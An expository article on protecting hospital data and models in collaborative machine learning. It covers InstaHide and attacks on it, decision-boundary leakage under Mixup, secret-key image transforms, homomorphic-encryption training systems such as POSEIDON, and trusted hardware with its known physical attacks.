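The theorem therefore no longer supports InstaHide, and its support was always weak. It concerns the hardest possible lists of vectors, but real images have a lot of structure that an attacker can use, as Huang and colleagues said themselves. The theorem also concerns a single sum, while the coordinator would receive many encodings of the same scan.

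They looked for such weaknesses by experiment. They encoded ten images 400 times each, compared simple statistics such as the average pixel value and its spread, and found no significant differences between encodings of different images. This shows that a few summary numbers don't identify the image, but a neural network comparing two whole encodings might still detect that they share an image, which is how the successful attack began. The researchers also trained a network to restore the flipped signs. It got only about half of them right, which the researchers judged too few for the attacks on Mixup to work.

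Finally, Huang, Song and colleagues (2020), in *InstaHide Challenge*, invited others to try to recover private images from their encodings. They published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images, 50 of each, with k = 6 and four public images in every blend. They scored an attempt by how closely each recovered picture resembled one of the two private images in the encoding. Carlini and colleagues solved the challenge, which was a fair test of central training because a coordinator would also collect 50 encodings of each image over 50 passes of training.

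### Labels and the model

InstaHide was designed to hide only the images. The coordinator receives the labels in blended form, and according to the slides, an encoding of a dog still shows that the picture is of a dog. This hardly matters for photographs, but a hospital's labels are diagnoses. Even if the encodings had kept the images hidden, the coordinator could have averaged the labels that hospital A sent. If 30 of its 100 scans showed tumours, the average would be about 0.3 in the version without public images. That average doesn't reveal any one patient's diagnosis, but a hospital may not want an outside company to know it. A blend labelled "100 per cent tumour" also reveals that every private scan in it came from a patient with a tumour.

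Huang and colleagues did not try to keep the model from the coordinator either, and in their security argument they assume the attacker has the weights from the start. Yousefzadeh's objection about decision boundaries is to this choice.

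## The view that the boundary must be hidden too

Huang and colleagues let the coordinator know the model. Yousefzadeh argued in 2021 that this undoes much of the benefit of hiding the images, because a coordinator training on blended images learns where the finished model's answers switch from one class to another.

The paper is preliminary work, four pages long without references, with no experiments or security proof. It also assumes that InstaHide hid the images, although Carlini and colleagues had broken the scheme the year before. The point about boundaries doesn't depend on that assumption.

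### Labels between classes

Yousefzadeh and Dianne O'Leary (2020), in *Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries*, used the term flip point for an input on the boundary, where a two-class model gives each class a score of exactly one half. They also pointed out that a developer can move the boundary by creating an input where the boundary should be, labeling it "half one class, half the other", and training the model on it.

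Mixup produces training examples much like this. A blend of a tumour scan and a healthy scan comes with a label between the two classes, which Yousefzadeh called a flip label. On this reading, the coordinator in InstaHide receives thousands of boundary points during normal training. Combining them gives it a good estimate of each class's region, which it could use to attack the model during training or afterwards.

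The argument has some force, because the hospitals have already decided that the coordinator might misuse what it gets. It can also go further than Yousefzadeh took it, because the blends and their labels show roughly how any network trained on them will behave. If the hospitals replaced the coordinator, and the new one trained a different network on the same data, the old coordinator would still know roughly where the boundary lies without ever seeing the new weights.

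### Where a blend lies

If a scan of class A lies at −1 on a line and a scan of class B lies at +1, with the boundary at 0, then a blend that gives A the weight λ lies at −λ + (1 − λ) = 1 − 2λ.

| Weight of A | Weight of B | Position | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | A |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | −0.30 | 65 per cent A, 35 per cent B |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | tied |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | +0.30 | 35 per cent A, 65 per cent B |
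| 0 | 1 | +1 | B |

Only the even blend lies on the boundary. The blend at −0.30, which gives one image the largest weight InstaHide allowed, is well inside A's region, and its label matches that position. The paper's statement that "each training sample is a point on a decision boundary" is therefore too strong.

Even blends are also rare. Mixup usually draws λ evenly from the range between 0 and 1, according to Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) in *Pushing Boundaries*, so an exact tie practically never happens and only a tenth of blends have a λ between 0.45 and 0.55. If half the scans show tumours, half of all pairs come from a single class and their blends aren't between classes at all. That leaves about one blend in twenty with a nearly tied label. (Developers can choose a distribution that keeps λ close to 0.5, and then the claim would be nearly right for every pair from different classes.)

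Untied labels still reveal information about the boundary. Suppose the model computes a score that is positive for A, negative for B and zero for a tie, and converts it into a probability in the standard way. The score that matches the label of the blend at −0.30 is ln(0.65/0.35), or about 0.62. For the blend at +0.30, it is about −0.62. Anyone who has both points can infer that the score crosses zero between them, and will correctly guess that it does so in the middle. With enough blends, a coordinator could estimate the model's scores all along the lines between training images.

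Those lines, like bisection between two scans, lead to a visible blend. However, an attacker most needs to look right next to a single scan, usually in a direction that doesn't lead towards any other patient's scan, and the blends contain little information about the points there.

InstaHide's sign flips weaken the claim further. In the example, a random flip moves the blend at −0.30 to +0.30 half the time, but its label remains "65 per cent A". The blend at +0.30 moves to −0.30 just as often, so after flipping, both positions carry both labels equally often and there is no boundary between them. On real images a network can still learn from the sizes of the pixel values, but in a different input space. Any boundary point that the coordinator holds is an encoded picture. To fool the hospitals' software, the coordinator would need an ordinary scan that falls on the wrong side of the boundary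 after the hospitals have blended and masked it with new random choices. This difficulty matters less for small photographs, which the network could also classify without encoding.

### What Mixup does to the boundary

Theoretical work on Mixup supports a weaker version of Yousefzadeh's claim, that blends carry a lot of information about where the boundary will be. Oh and Yun (2023), in *Provable Benefit of Mixup for Finding Optimal Decision Boundaries*, studied two classes that form clouds of points with a straight boundary between them. When the clouds are tight and far apart, many lines separate the training examples perfectly, and hardly any examples lie near the best line to help identify it. To get close to that line, ordinary training needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with how separable the classes are. With Mixup, the number grows only with the square of the separability,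 because blends of the two classes fall in the gap.

The training loss shows why those blends are so informative. For a blend with a tied label and a score of z, the loss is

½·log(1 + e^(−z)) + ½·log(1 + e^z).

This is smallest when z is zero, at about 0.69, and rises to 1.13 when z is 2 or −2. Training therefore pushes the score at that point towards zero, which puts the boundary there. In this simple setting, Oh and Yun proved that Mixup's average loss leads to the best possible boundary. Methods that cut a piece out of one image and paste it into another can lead to the wrong one.

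*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2021) shows that an ideal Mixup classifier labels any point by averaging the labels of all the blends that land there or very close by. If a point lies only on lines that connect class A with other classes, and is always nearer to the A end, the ideal classifier predicts A. A's region can therefore reach halfway to the nearest other class. In an experiment on two interlocking half-moons of points, an ordinary network separated them with a nearly straight line, whereas the Mixup networks learned a boundary that curved between them.

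The same formula can give a blend a misleading label. Suppose three scans lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2, the outer two are healthy, the middle one shows a tumour, and all blends are even. Of the nine ways to draw a first and a second scan, three produce a blend at 1. Two of these combine the outer scans and are labelled "healthy", while the third combines the tumour scan with itself. The average label at 1 is therefore two thirds healthy, and the classifier gets the tumour scan wrong. Chidambaram and colleagues trained a small network on this arrangement with λ usually close to 0.5, and it gave the middle point a 65 per cent probability of belonging to the outer class. When λ varied over the whole range, that probability was 16 per cent and the network classified all three points correctly.

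They noted that an attacker might exploit such failures but would need to know how training drew the blending weights. A coordinator that receives blended labels can work out those weights from the labels. The failures seem rare with real images, because blends seldom come close to an image of a third class. On three standard image collections, networks trained almost entirely on even blends had accuracy on the original training images within one percentage point of ordinary networks' accuracy.

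Exact midpoints would reveal much more than a boundary. If m₁₂ is the midpoint of scans 1 and 2, and so on, then

scan 1 = m₁₂ + m₁₃ − m₂₃.

Chidambaram and colleagues proved that with six or more images, the full set of midpoints almost always determines the originals, even if the pairings are unknown. A coordinator that had such midpoints without masks could work out the original scans.

The best experimental support for Yousefzadeh comes from Fisher and colleagues, who examined the last layer before the output in networks trained with Mixup. Blends of two images from the same class clustered at one point for that class. Blends from different classes lay in narrow channels along the boundary, with the most even blends nearest the middle. In networks trained without Mixup, the area between the classes was disordered. The Mixup pattern appeared in two kinds of network and three image datasets.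 The blends therefore trace the boundary, at least inside the network, but the coordinator needs the weights to see this because it must run the blends through the network.

### The weights are enough

A coordinator that trains the model has its weights, so it can find the boundary without any blends. The nearest flip point to a scan is the closest image for which the model's top two classes tie, and finding it is an optimisation problem. In Yousefzadeh's earlier work with O'Leary (2020), solving this problem took less than a second on a 2017 laptop for the credit and similar datasets. Each step of the search takes less computation than adding one more example to a training step, so anyone with the computing power to train the model can run the search for every scan.

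Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, did the same for a network that tells ships from planes. Estimating the distance to the boundary from the slope of the score, on the assumption that the boundary is flat, sometimes gave a distance 20 times too short. Moving the image in the direction of the slope until the network's answer changed worked much better. The crossing was on average only 6 per cent further away than the nearest boundary point they found, although 7 per cent of images left the range of valid pixel values before reaching the boundary. *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (2019) gives a more careful method for difficult cases. It starts with an altered network for which the scan is already on the boundary, changes that network back to the real one in small steps, and tracks the nearest boundary point at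 each step.

These methods give the coordinator the boundary point nearest to any scan it chooses, which is what an attacker wants, while blends give it points scattered between patients. If InstaHide had used no blended labels, the coordinator would have known just as much about the model's weaknesses.

This changes what follows from Yousefzadeh's argument. Encoding the images differently hides the boundary only if the coordinator can't read the weights or doesn't know what kind of input they apply to.

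### A decoder inside the model

Yousefzadeh proposed to stop blending and to send each image in a coded form that only the model can decode. The code is a shearlet transform, a tool from image processing. It measures how strongly an image matches each of a large family of small patterns, all of which come from a single generating function ψ by stretching, slanting and shifting:

ψ_{a,s,t}(x) = a^(−3/4)·ψ(A_a⁻¹ S_s⁻¹ (x − t)).

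Here x is a position in the image, A_a stretches the pattern by a factor of a in one direction and √a in the other, S_s slants it by s, and t shifts it. The factor in front keeps the pattern's total energy constant. Each coefficient is the sum of the pixel-by-pixel products of the image and a pattern.

Long, thin, slanted patterns are good at picking up edges. The definition comes from Andrade-Loarca, Kutyniok and Öktem (2019), in *Shearlets as Feature Extractor for Semantic Edge Detection*, who used the coefficients to find edges in photographs and medical scans. An older method rotated its patterns instead of slanting them, but rotation doesn't fit well on a grid of pixels, as Kutyniok, Lim and Reisenhofer (2014) explain in *ShearLab 3D*. None of this was designed for secrecy. Yousefzadeh's idea was to make ψ the secret key, in the following steps:

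1. The hospitals agree on a function ψ. They put it into a decoding module inside the model and don't tell the coordinator what it is.
2. Each hospital computes the coefficients of its scans and sends those instead of the scans. It cuts the patterns off at the edges of the image, which makes the coefficients complex numbers and, Yousefzadeh expected, harder to decode.
3. The coordinator feeds the coefficients into the model, where the decoder rebuilds each scan.
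4. The rest of the network trains on the rebuilt scans in the usual way.
5. After training, the hospitals can remove the decoder and give the network ordinary scans.

In principle, this has clear advantages over InstaHide. The network trains on real images, so it loses no accuracy to blending, and the coordinator receives no labels that fall between classes. The coordinator would still need the diagnoses as labels, and the paper doesn't discuss how to protect them. Yousefzadeh left it to future work to show that the images are hard to infer from the coefficients.

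### What the coordinator could still see

The main problem is that the coordinator runs the model, which includes the decoder. To adjust the first layer after the decoder, training software multiplies that layer's input by an error signal from later layers. The input is the rebuilt scan, so every scan has to be in the coordinator's memory in readable form at some point during training. Even an honest-but-curious coordinator could save the scans by adding one line of code.

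The boundary isn't hidden either. The hospitals can remove the decoder after training because the remaining layers are an ordinary image classifier. The coordinator can do the same. It then has all the weights of a classifier that takes plain scans, so it can calculate the nearest boundary point to any scan.

Suppose that the coordinator somehow couldn't look inside the decoder. The code would still be weak, because a shearlet transform is linear: each coefficient is a weighted sum of pixel values. Take an image with two pixels and a coefficient p·x₁ + q·x₂, where p and q are secret. The coordinator knows that the image (10, 4) has the coefficient 38 and that (2, 6) has 18. This gives

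10p + 4q = 38 and 2p + 6q = 18,

so p is 3 and q is 2. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, 3,072 sufficiently different known images would give away the weights behind every coefficient. Complex coefficients don't change this, since a complex number is just two ordinary ones.

Far fewer known images would probably be enough. Kutyniok and colleagues compute the transform by sliding a set of filters across the image, reusing the same few weights at different positions. If the hospitals kept the coefficients at full resolution, a single known image could reveal most of a filter. The Fourier transform turns sliding into multiplication, so the coordinator could recover the filter by dividing the transformed coefficients by the transformed image at each frequency the image contains. Cutting the patterns off at the edges complicates the algebra but keeps it linear.

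A single employee at one hospital could supply known images, or the key itself, since all the hospitals share it. The coordinator could also feed coefficients of its choosing into the decoder if it could read the output.

Some information leaks even without the key. A shearlet system that allows stable reconstruction satisfies

A·‖x‖² ≤ (sum of the squared coefficients) ≤ B·‖x‖²

for every image x, where ‖x‖ is the image's length and A and B are fixed positive numbers. Because the transform is linear, the same holds for the difference between two images. Two nearly identical scans therefore have nearly identical coefficients, and the coordinator could tell that they probably came from the same patient. A proper cipher would make even identical scans look unrelated. *Digital Shearlet Transforms* (2011) treats a small ratio between B and A as desirable, since it makes reconstruction efficient,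 but it also means that the coefficients preserve distances more faithfully.

The idea would work if we also assumed that the coordinator cannot observe the model while it runs and never gets its weights in readable form. Trusted hardware or encrypted computation might provide this. The protection would have to cover the whole network, because if it covered only the decoder, the decoder would still output readable scans. But the shearlets would then be unnecessary, because the hospitals could send their scans to the protected program under any standard cipher, which cryptographers have tested far more thoroughly than a secret ψ.

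### Models that need a secret key

A more promising design leaves out the decoder. The network trains directly on transformed images, and the hospitals transform each new scan in the same way before classifying it. Networks can often learn from such inputs. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's ship-and-plane network classified 84 per cent of test images correctly. Instead of pixels, it used 200 out of 4,096 coefficients computed with wavelets, the predecessors of shearlets.

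Researchers at Tokyo Metropolitan University have studied transformations of this kind since before Yousefzadeh's paper, under the name learnable image encryption. A typical method only divides the image into small blocks and uses a secret key to shuffle the pixels inside each block or invert some of their values. The original aim was to hide images from the party that trains on them. In *Adversarial Test on Learnable Image Encryption*, AprilPyone, Sirichotedumrong and Kiya (2019) tested whether it also made networks harder to fool, and found some resistance. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) developed this into a defence. *Piracy-Resistant DNN Watermarking by Block-Wise Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2021) explains that such defences use the key to control the model's decision boundary, and mentions a related use in which a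 stolen model is useless without the key. Kiya, MaungMaung and colleagues (2022) survey all these applications in *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key*.

The toy classifier from the first section, which computed 3·size + 4·brightness − 3.5, shows how a key can interfere with an attack. If the secret key is to swap the two inputs, a model trained on the swapped inputs learns 4·first + 3·second − 3.5 and gives the same answers as before. An attacker who has these weights but doesn't know about the swap assumes that the first input is size. For the tumour scan at (0.5, 0.6), the attacker calculates a score of 0.3 and expects to just reach the boundary by lowering size by 0.048 and brightness by 0.036. When the hospitals swap the inputs and run the model, the altered scan scores 0.11 and is still classified as "tumour".

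Doubling the change would have worked, so in this small example the key makes the attack only a little harder. With thousands of shuffled pixels, the direction the attacker calculates would be much less related to the right one. A block of four by four pixels can be shuffled in about 21 trillion ways. As with InstaHide, though, a large number of possible keys is weak evidence of security, because neighbouring pixels in a real image are similar and an attacker can use this to rule out most of the keys.

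A coordinator could in principle train a model like this without the key. It would have the weights and could compute the boundary among transformed images, but it couldn't tell which change to an ordinary scan would cross that boundary. This is close to what Yousefzadeh wanted. InstaHide didn't offer it, because its random choices were new for every image and anyone could make them, so the model didn't depend on a lasting secret.

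However, a secret that stays the same leaves patterns that a network can learn. In *Beyond Classification*, Ranke, Hübner and colleagues (2026) trained networks from scratch on images transformed with a fixed key, without giving them the key or any ordinary images. With every transformation, the networks recognised 15 kinds of animal much more accurately than chance. A network trained on ordinary images was 87 per cent accurate on the same task.

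In another test, the networks had to put shuffled pieces of an image back in order. Some still managed this when the key had scrambled the pixels inside each piece. They had learned traces that the key leaves in particular positions, and when Ranke and colleagues changed the key, performance fell towards chance. The result confirms that a model can depend on its key, and shows that the key's effects are regular enough for a network to learn. Earlier researchers had used puzzle-solving programs to reconstruct pictures from scrambled blocks. Ranke and colleagues warn that even a transformed image that looks nothing like the original may not be guaranteed private. They did not test whether someone with the weights could fool the classifiers.

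The key fills a gap in the analogy with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the model now has a secret separate from its weights. But replacing the key probably requires retraining the model, as replacing the weights does. The key is also hard to keep secret, because every hospital must hold it to use the model, and a single scan in both its plain and its shuffled form can reveal how the pixels moved. And it does not stop an attacker who can submit scans to the hospitals' software and see the answers. The software applies the key to every scan it receives, so the attacker can find the boundary by bisection without knowing that a key exists.

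## The view that the coordinator should compute on what it cannot read

Yousefzadeh's secret decoder would not have hidden the boundary, because a coordinator that runs the training can read the weights. Two technologies can hide the weights from it. With homomorphic encryption, the coordinator computes on encrypted values without decrypting them. With trusted hardware, the coordinator's machine trains the model on unencrypted data inside a region of the processor that the coordinator can't inspect. Encrypted training is slow. Trusted hardware is much faster, but people with physical access to the machine have broken it, and the coordinator usually has that access.

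### Adding numbers under encryption

Suppose the hospitals hold the private values 4, 7 and 1 again, and want the coordinator to add them without learning either the values or the total. In a toy version of today's schemes, all arithmetic wraps around at 1,000 and the hospitals have a secret key, 17. To encrypt a value m, a hospital draws a random number a and a small error e, and sends the pair

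(a, 17·a + 10·m + e).

| Hospital | Value | a | Error | Encrypted pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 | 123 | 1 | (123, 132) |
| B | 7 | 58 | −1 | (58, 55) |
| C | 1 | 311 | 2 | (311, 299) |
| Sum | 12 | 492 | 2 | (492, 486) |

The coordinator adds the pairs and gets (492, 486), which it cannot read. Anyone with the key can multiply 492 by 17, which wraps around to 364, and subtract that from 486 to get 122. Dividing by 10 and rounding gives 12.

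Multiplying by a known number also works. Tripling A's pair gives (369, 396), which decrypts to 123 and so to 12, three times the original 4.

The errors provide the security. Without them, anyone who knew one of A's values could work out the key from A's message with simple algebra. A real key consists of thousands of numbers, and the small errors turn an easy set of equations into one that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. Cryptographers call this problem learning with errors, or LWE. (The toy key would fall to a thousand guesses.)

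The errors also limit how much anyone can calculate. The error in the total is 2, and the error in the tripled value is 3. Once an error reaches 5, rounding gives the wrong answer. Real schemes tolerate larger errors, but multiplying two encrypted values makes the error grow quickly, and a neural network needs many multiplications in a row. A step called bootstrapping replaces an encrypted value with a new encryption of the same number that has a smaller error, but this takes a lot of computation.

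Two homomorphic encryption schemes, BFV and CKKS, are common in federated learning. BFV calculates exactly on whole numbers, while CKKS calculates approximately on decimals, which suits neural networks better. Both can pack thousands of values into one encrypted message and process them together.

### Who holds the key

Even with encryption, the coordinator may be able to read the global model. This depends on who can decrypt what, and designers have chosen three arrangements.

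In some systems the clients encrypt only their updates and the coordinator ends up with the readable total, which protects the data but leaves the model exposed. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) describes one such scheme, xMK-CKKS, in which every client holds a share of the secret key and all of them must help to decrypt anything. The coordinator learns what it would learn under secure aggregation, and in both cases all the clients but one could collude to work out the last client's update.

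In other systems, all clients share one secret key. They train a readable model, encrypt their updates, and send them to the coordinator, which adds them up and returns the encrypted total for the clients to decrypt. The coordinator can read neither the updates nor the models that result from them. But if even one client passed it the key, it could decrypt every update and every version of the model it had stored, so each hospital depends on the employees of all the others to keep the key secret.

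The most protective arrangement splits the decryption key among all clients and keeps the weights encrypted while they train, so nobody, including the clients, can read the model during training.

| Arrangement | Who can read the global model | Who must collude to read hospital A's update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The coordinator gets the decrypted total | Coordinator and clients | All the other clients |
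| Clients share one key | Clients | The coordinator and any one client |
| The key is split and the model stays encrypted | Nobody during training | Impossible without A's own share of the key |

A key can be split into shares that add up to it. The toy key of 17 is the sum of 640, 215 and 162, once the total wraps around at 1000. To decrypt (492, 486), each hospital multiplies 492 by its share, which gives 880, 780 and 704 with the same wraparound. These add up to 364, the same result as with the whole key. In real schemes each hospital also adds a small error to its result, since otherwise the others could divide by 492 and recover its share. If B and C collude, they know their shares add up to 377, but A's share, and therefore the key, could still be any number from 0 to 999.

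### POSEIDON

Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues (2021) believed their system, *POSEIDON*, was the first to train neural networks among any number of parties while keeping the model encrypted under a key split among them. It has no separate coordinator. The parties form a tree, and the one at the root does the coordinator's work. Since the root handles only encrypted gradients and weights, an outside company could probably take over much of that role.

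Training goes as follows:

1. Each hospital generates its own share of the secret key and never shows it to anyone. Together the hospitals produce a public key, with which anyone can encrypt. The complete secret key never exists in one place.
2. The root encrypts the starting weights and sends them to the others.
3. Each hospital runs a batch of its own scans through the encrypted weights and gets encrypted predictions. It compares these with its labels and works backwards through the layers to find an encrypted gradient. This is ordinary backpropagation carried out under encryption.
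4. The hospitals add up their encrypted gradients on the way back to the root, which updates the encrypted weights and starts the next round.

The scans stay on the hospital's machines, so they don't need encrypting. The first layer therefore only multiplies encrypted weights by unencrypted pixel values. Every later layer has to multiply encrypted values by encrypted weights, which takes more computation.

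The scheme can add and multiply but cannot compare two numbers, so anything in the network that isn't a sum or a product needs a substitute. Sav and colleagues replaced the functions between layers with polynomials that approximate them over a limited range, and kept the inputs inside that range by normalising the data and choosing the starting weights carefully. Their network takes the average of several neighbouring values where a network would normally take the largest. With all the data in one place and no encryption, these polynomials reduced accuracy on the MNIST handwritten digits from 92.1 to 91.3 per cent.

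The system also has to keep errors small. In CKKS, an encrypted value has a limited number of levels, which measure how many more multiplications it can undergo. A newly encrypted value started with six levels in the experiments. If degree-3 polynomials replace the activation functions, each layer uses four levels in the forward pass and five in the backward pass. A three-layer network would need 27 levels, so the hospitals must refresh the values repeatedly for every training example.

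Sav and colleagues made the hospitals do this refreshing together because it is several orders of magnitude more efficient than having one machine do it alone. Each hospital adds a random mask to the encrypted value, and together they decrypt the masked result, which looks random. Each hospital then encrypts its mask, and subtracting these encrypted masks from the result leaves a fresh encryption of the original value. While the masked numbers are readable, the hospitals can also rearrange or average them with almost no extra work, which Sav and colleagues use to avoid some of the slowest encrypted operations.

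POSEIDON also saves time by the way it packs weights into encrypted messages. Adding up values within one message requires rotating its contents, and a rotation takes about a hundred times as long as an addition. POSEIDON packs one layer's weights by rows and the next layer's by columns, so each layer's output lines up with the next layer and the system needs few rotations.

The model also stays encrypted after training. A doctor who wants a prediction encrypts the new scan with the public key, and any hospital can run the model on it. All the hospitals then re-encrypt the answer so that only the doctor can read it.

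Sav and colleagues prove that if N − 1 of the N parties collude, they learn nothing about the last party's data or the model beyond what they can deduce from their own data. The proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol. A drawback of the protocol is that any hospital can stop the others from using the model. If C leaves the project or loses its share of the key, A and B can neither decrypt the model nor run it.

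The main experiments compared POSEIDON with a party that trained alone on its own data and with unencrypted training on everybody's data:

| Data | Parties | One party alone | All data, unencrypted | POSEIDON | Training time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Breast tumours, 9 measurements each | 10 | 93.9% | 97.8% | 96.9% | 1.5 minutes |
| Credit card defaults | 10 | 79.6% | 81.4% | 80.2% | 8.6 minutes |
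| MNIST | 10 | 87.8% | 92.1% | 89.9% | 88 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 28.0% | 63.6% | 61.1% | 185 hours (estimate) |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 8.2% | 43.6% | 41.1% | 1,404 hours (estimate) |

For the CIFAR photographs, Sav and colleagues extrapolated the times from single rounds and measured accuracy in an unencrypted simulation.

The MNIST network had three layers with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, or roughly 55,000 weights. Its accuracy was poor even without encryption, since ordinary training on MNIST can exceed 99 per cent. One reason is that it trained for 1,000 rounds of 100 images, less than two passes through the 60,000 training images. So encryption indirectly reduces accuracy by limiting how much training is practical for the hospitals. In a longer run with three parties and a wider network, accuracy reached 96.2 per cent, but training took 73 hours.

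These times also come from ten servers on a simulated network with a delay of 0.17 milliseconds, which is typical of machines in one building. Hospitals in different cities would wait longer for each joint refresh.

Multiparty computation was much faster on the same task. In this technique, the owners split their data into random-looking shares and give them to a few servers, which calculate on the shares together. FALCON, a three-server system of this kind, needed 0.56 hours, compared with 73 for POSEIDON. But FALCON relies on a majority of its servers being honest, and each hospital has to send shares of its scans off-site. POSEIDON was slower because it tolerates collusion among all the other parties. It was still far faster than earlier systems in which a single server trained on encrypted data. One of those took 33,840 seconds to process a batch of 60 examples on a single thread, while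 POSEIDON with ten parties took 6.3 seconds.

### Costs in 2025 and 2026

Encryption adds much less computing time when the clients can read the model and the coordinator only has to add. Zorz (2026), in *Privacy-preserving AI can protect your heart data, the bill is the problem*, reports on a dissertation by Beyazıt Bestami Yüksel at Istanbul Technical University, who divided about 21,800 heart recordings among simulated hospitals. When each hospital had different patients but the same kinds of measurements, as the three hospitals with their scans do, encryption added about 30 per cent to the computing time. It added about 450 per cent when the hospitals held different information about the same patients, and 1,200 per cent in the most mixed arrangement. Accuracy stayed between about 97 and 99.9 per cent throughout.

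For phones and small devices, message size can matter more than computing time, because encrypted values are much larger than the originals. Correia, Silva and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Federated Learning* with hybrid encryption. A client encrypts its update with PASTA, a conventional cipher whose output is compact, and encrypts only the short PASTA key with BFV. The coordinator then runs PASTA's decryption procedure inside the BFV encryption, which produces a BFV-encrypted update ready for adding, without ever seeing the update or the PASTA key.

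Twelve clients trained on MNIST for ten rounds and reached 97.6 per cent accuracy, against 98.9 per cent without encryption. Uploads were more than 2,000 times smaller than with BFV alone, and the clients' running time fell by 30 per cent. However, the coordinator's computation for each client rose by a factor of about 15,621, so a task that took a tenth of a second would take 26 minutes.

All twelve clients used the same BFV key, which creates a risk even if the coordinator is honest. Costa, Correia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning using Hybrid Homomorphic Encryption*, describe how one client could intercept another's message, use the shared key to recover that client's PASTA key, and decrypt its update. They propose that each client either hide its PASTA key behind a mask that only it and the coordinator know, or wrap the encrypted key in another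 layer of encryption that only the coordinator can remove. Masking adds almost no overhead. Both remedies stop a client that acts alone, but a client that colludes with the coordinator can still read everything. The design also needs an outside authority that everyone trusts to hand out the keys.

*FuSeFL* (Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini, 2025) also hides the model from the clients, using multiparty computation between pairs of clients. Two servers each hold a random-looking share of the global model, and the two shares add up to the real weights. A weight of 3 might be 640 on one server and 363 on the other, with sums wrapping around at 1,000. Each server sends its share to one client of a pair. Each client also splits its data into two shares, keeps one and gives the other to its partner. The pair then trains on the shares together. The clients can add shares without communicating, but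 to multiply them they exchange masked values and use up random numbers prepared in advance. After training, each client returns its share of the updated model to one of the servers, and the servers average the shares from all pairs.

With 16,000 simulated clients, an epoch of training was up to 13 times faster than with AriaNN-FL, an earlier system in which the server had to train with each client. The gain comes from spreading the work, since the underlying cryptography is the same and the clients exchange about twice as much data. Small networks reached between 96.4 and 99.2 per cent accuracy on MNIST with 16 clients. All the tests ran on one four-core computer, so they provide little evidence about delays between real institutions.

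If two paired clients combined their shares, they could read the model. Ghoflsaz Ghinani and Sadredini prevent this by keeping partners anonymous and changing the pairs every round. The clients have to trust one of the two servers, which chooses the pairs and passes on their messages. This arrangement may be reasonable with thousands of clients, but with three hospitals, one would have no partner and the other two would know whom they were working with.

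None of these experiments trained anything close to a modern image classifier while hiding its weights from everyone. The systems that hid the weights from the clients used small networks, mostly on handwritten digits. The hybrid scheme's accuracy was close to normal because its clients train on readable weights.

### Trusted hardware

A processor can calculate much faster on readable numbers than on encrypted ones, so trusted hardware decrypts the data but restricts who can see it. This protection depends on isolation, attestation and published code.

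Isolation means that the processor encrypts a protected program's memory. The machine's owner and operating system can start or stop the program, but they see only encrypted memory. Google uses both AMD's version, SEV-SNP, and Intel's, TDX.

Attestation lets a remote client check which program is running. The processor computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character is altered, and signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. If they match, the client sends its data, encrypted so that only that program can read it.

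A fingerprint is useful only to someone who knows what the program does. The source code therefore has to be public, and compiling it has to produce the same fingerprint every time, so that outsiders can confirm that the running program was built from the code they read.

Google combines these in the system that now trains its keyboard models. As Daly and colleagues describe it, a group of protected machines acts as a key manager. Each phone's upload carries a policy that contains the exact training program allowed to read it, and the key manager gives the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matches the policy. The key manager's own software is also in the public log. The keys expire, so Google has to finish within a set period, such as 30 days. A main machine runs the program and distributes work to other machines after checking their attestation.

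The system also has to stop the operator from running the program repeatedly. If a program adds random noise to a total before releasing it, an operator that could restart it from the same point a thousand times could average the noise away. In Daly and colleagues' system, the key manager records the program's state whenever a result leaves the protected machines. If a program that releases a model every ten rounds crashes in round 206, it may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one. Takagi and Hasegawa (2026), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, study the same weakness, which arises because this kind of training has to keep a record of what it has already released. They note that earlier work assumed a server that follows the protocol.

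Google has trained models of up to 10 million weights this way, using as few as 14 machines and no graphics processors. The largest had about 180 times as many weights as POSEIDON's digit network. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) describes a Google system that runs whole language models inside protected machines to analyse how people use generative AI.

Google still receives the keyboard model in readable form, but the hospitals could approve a program that encrypts the finished model so that only they can decrypt it. The coordinator would then supply the machines without learning the scans or the weights. Protected hardware can also hide the model from the clients. Daly and colleagues mention Intel's OpenFL, which runs the clients' part of the training inside protected regions so that clients can't copy the model or tamper with their updates.

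### Attacks on the hardware

An attacker who can open the server can defeat this protection with cheap equipment, because the processor always encrypts the same value in the same place to the same result. In October 2025, a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between the processor and current DDR5 memory. By matching repeated patterns, they extracted the key that signs attestations on Intel's hardware, and secret keys from a program running inside AMD's. A few weeks earlier, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham had broken both makers' protection on older DDR4 memory with Battering RAM, a device that cost about $50 to build.

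A stolen attestation key is worse than a single leak because whoever has it can make an ordinary computer appear to be a protected one. Clients that rely on the signature alone will then send that computer their data.

Intel and AMD replied that these products are not meant to withstand attacks requiring physical access. That is a fair answer for a customer who mainly fears hackers or other tenants of the same cloud, but it helps the hospitals much less, because the coordinator they distrust may own the building that houses the machines. The hospitals could reduce the risk by insisting that the coordinator rent machines from a large cloud company, whose technicians would have little reason to tamper with them, though they would then have to trust that company's guards and procedures.

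Some attacks need no physical access. The operator can observe how long a protected program takes or which parts of memory it uses, and these side channels can reveal something about the data. Daly and colleagues cite a 2026 study of side channels in privacy software on such machines. Their system also lets the operator see which uploads it uses in each round, but not their contents.

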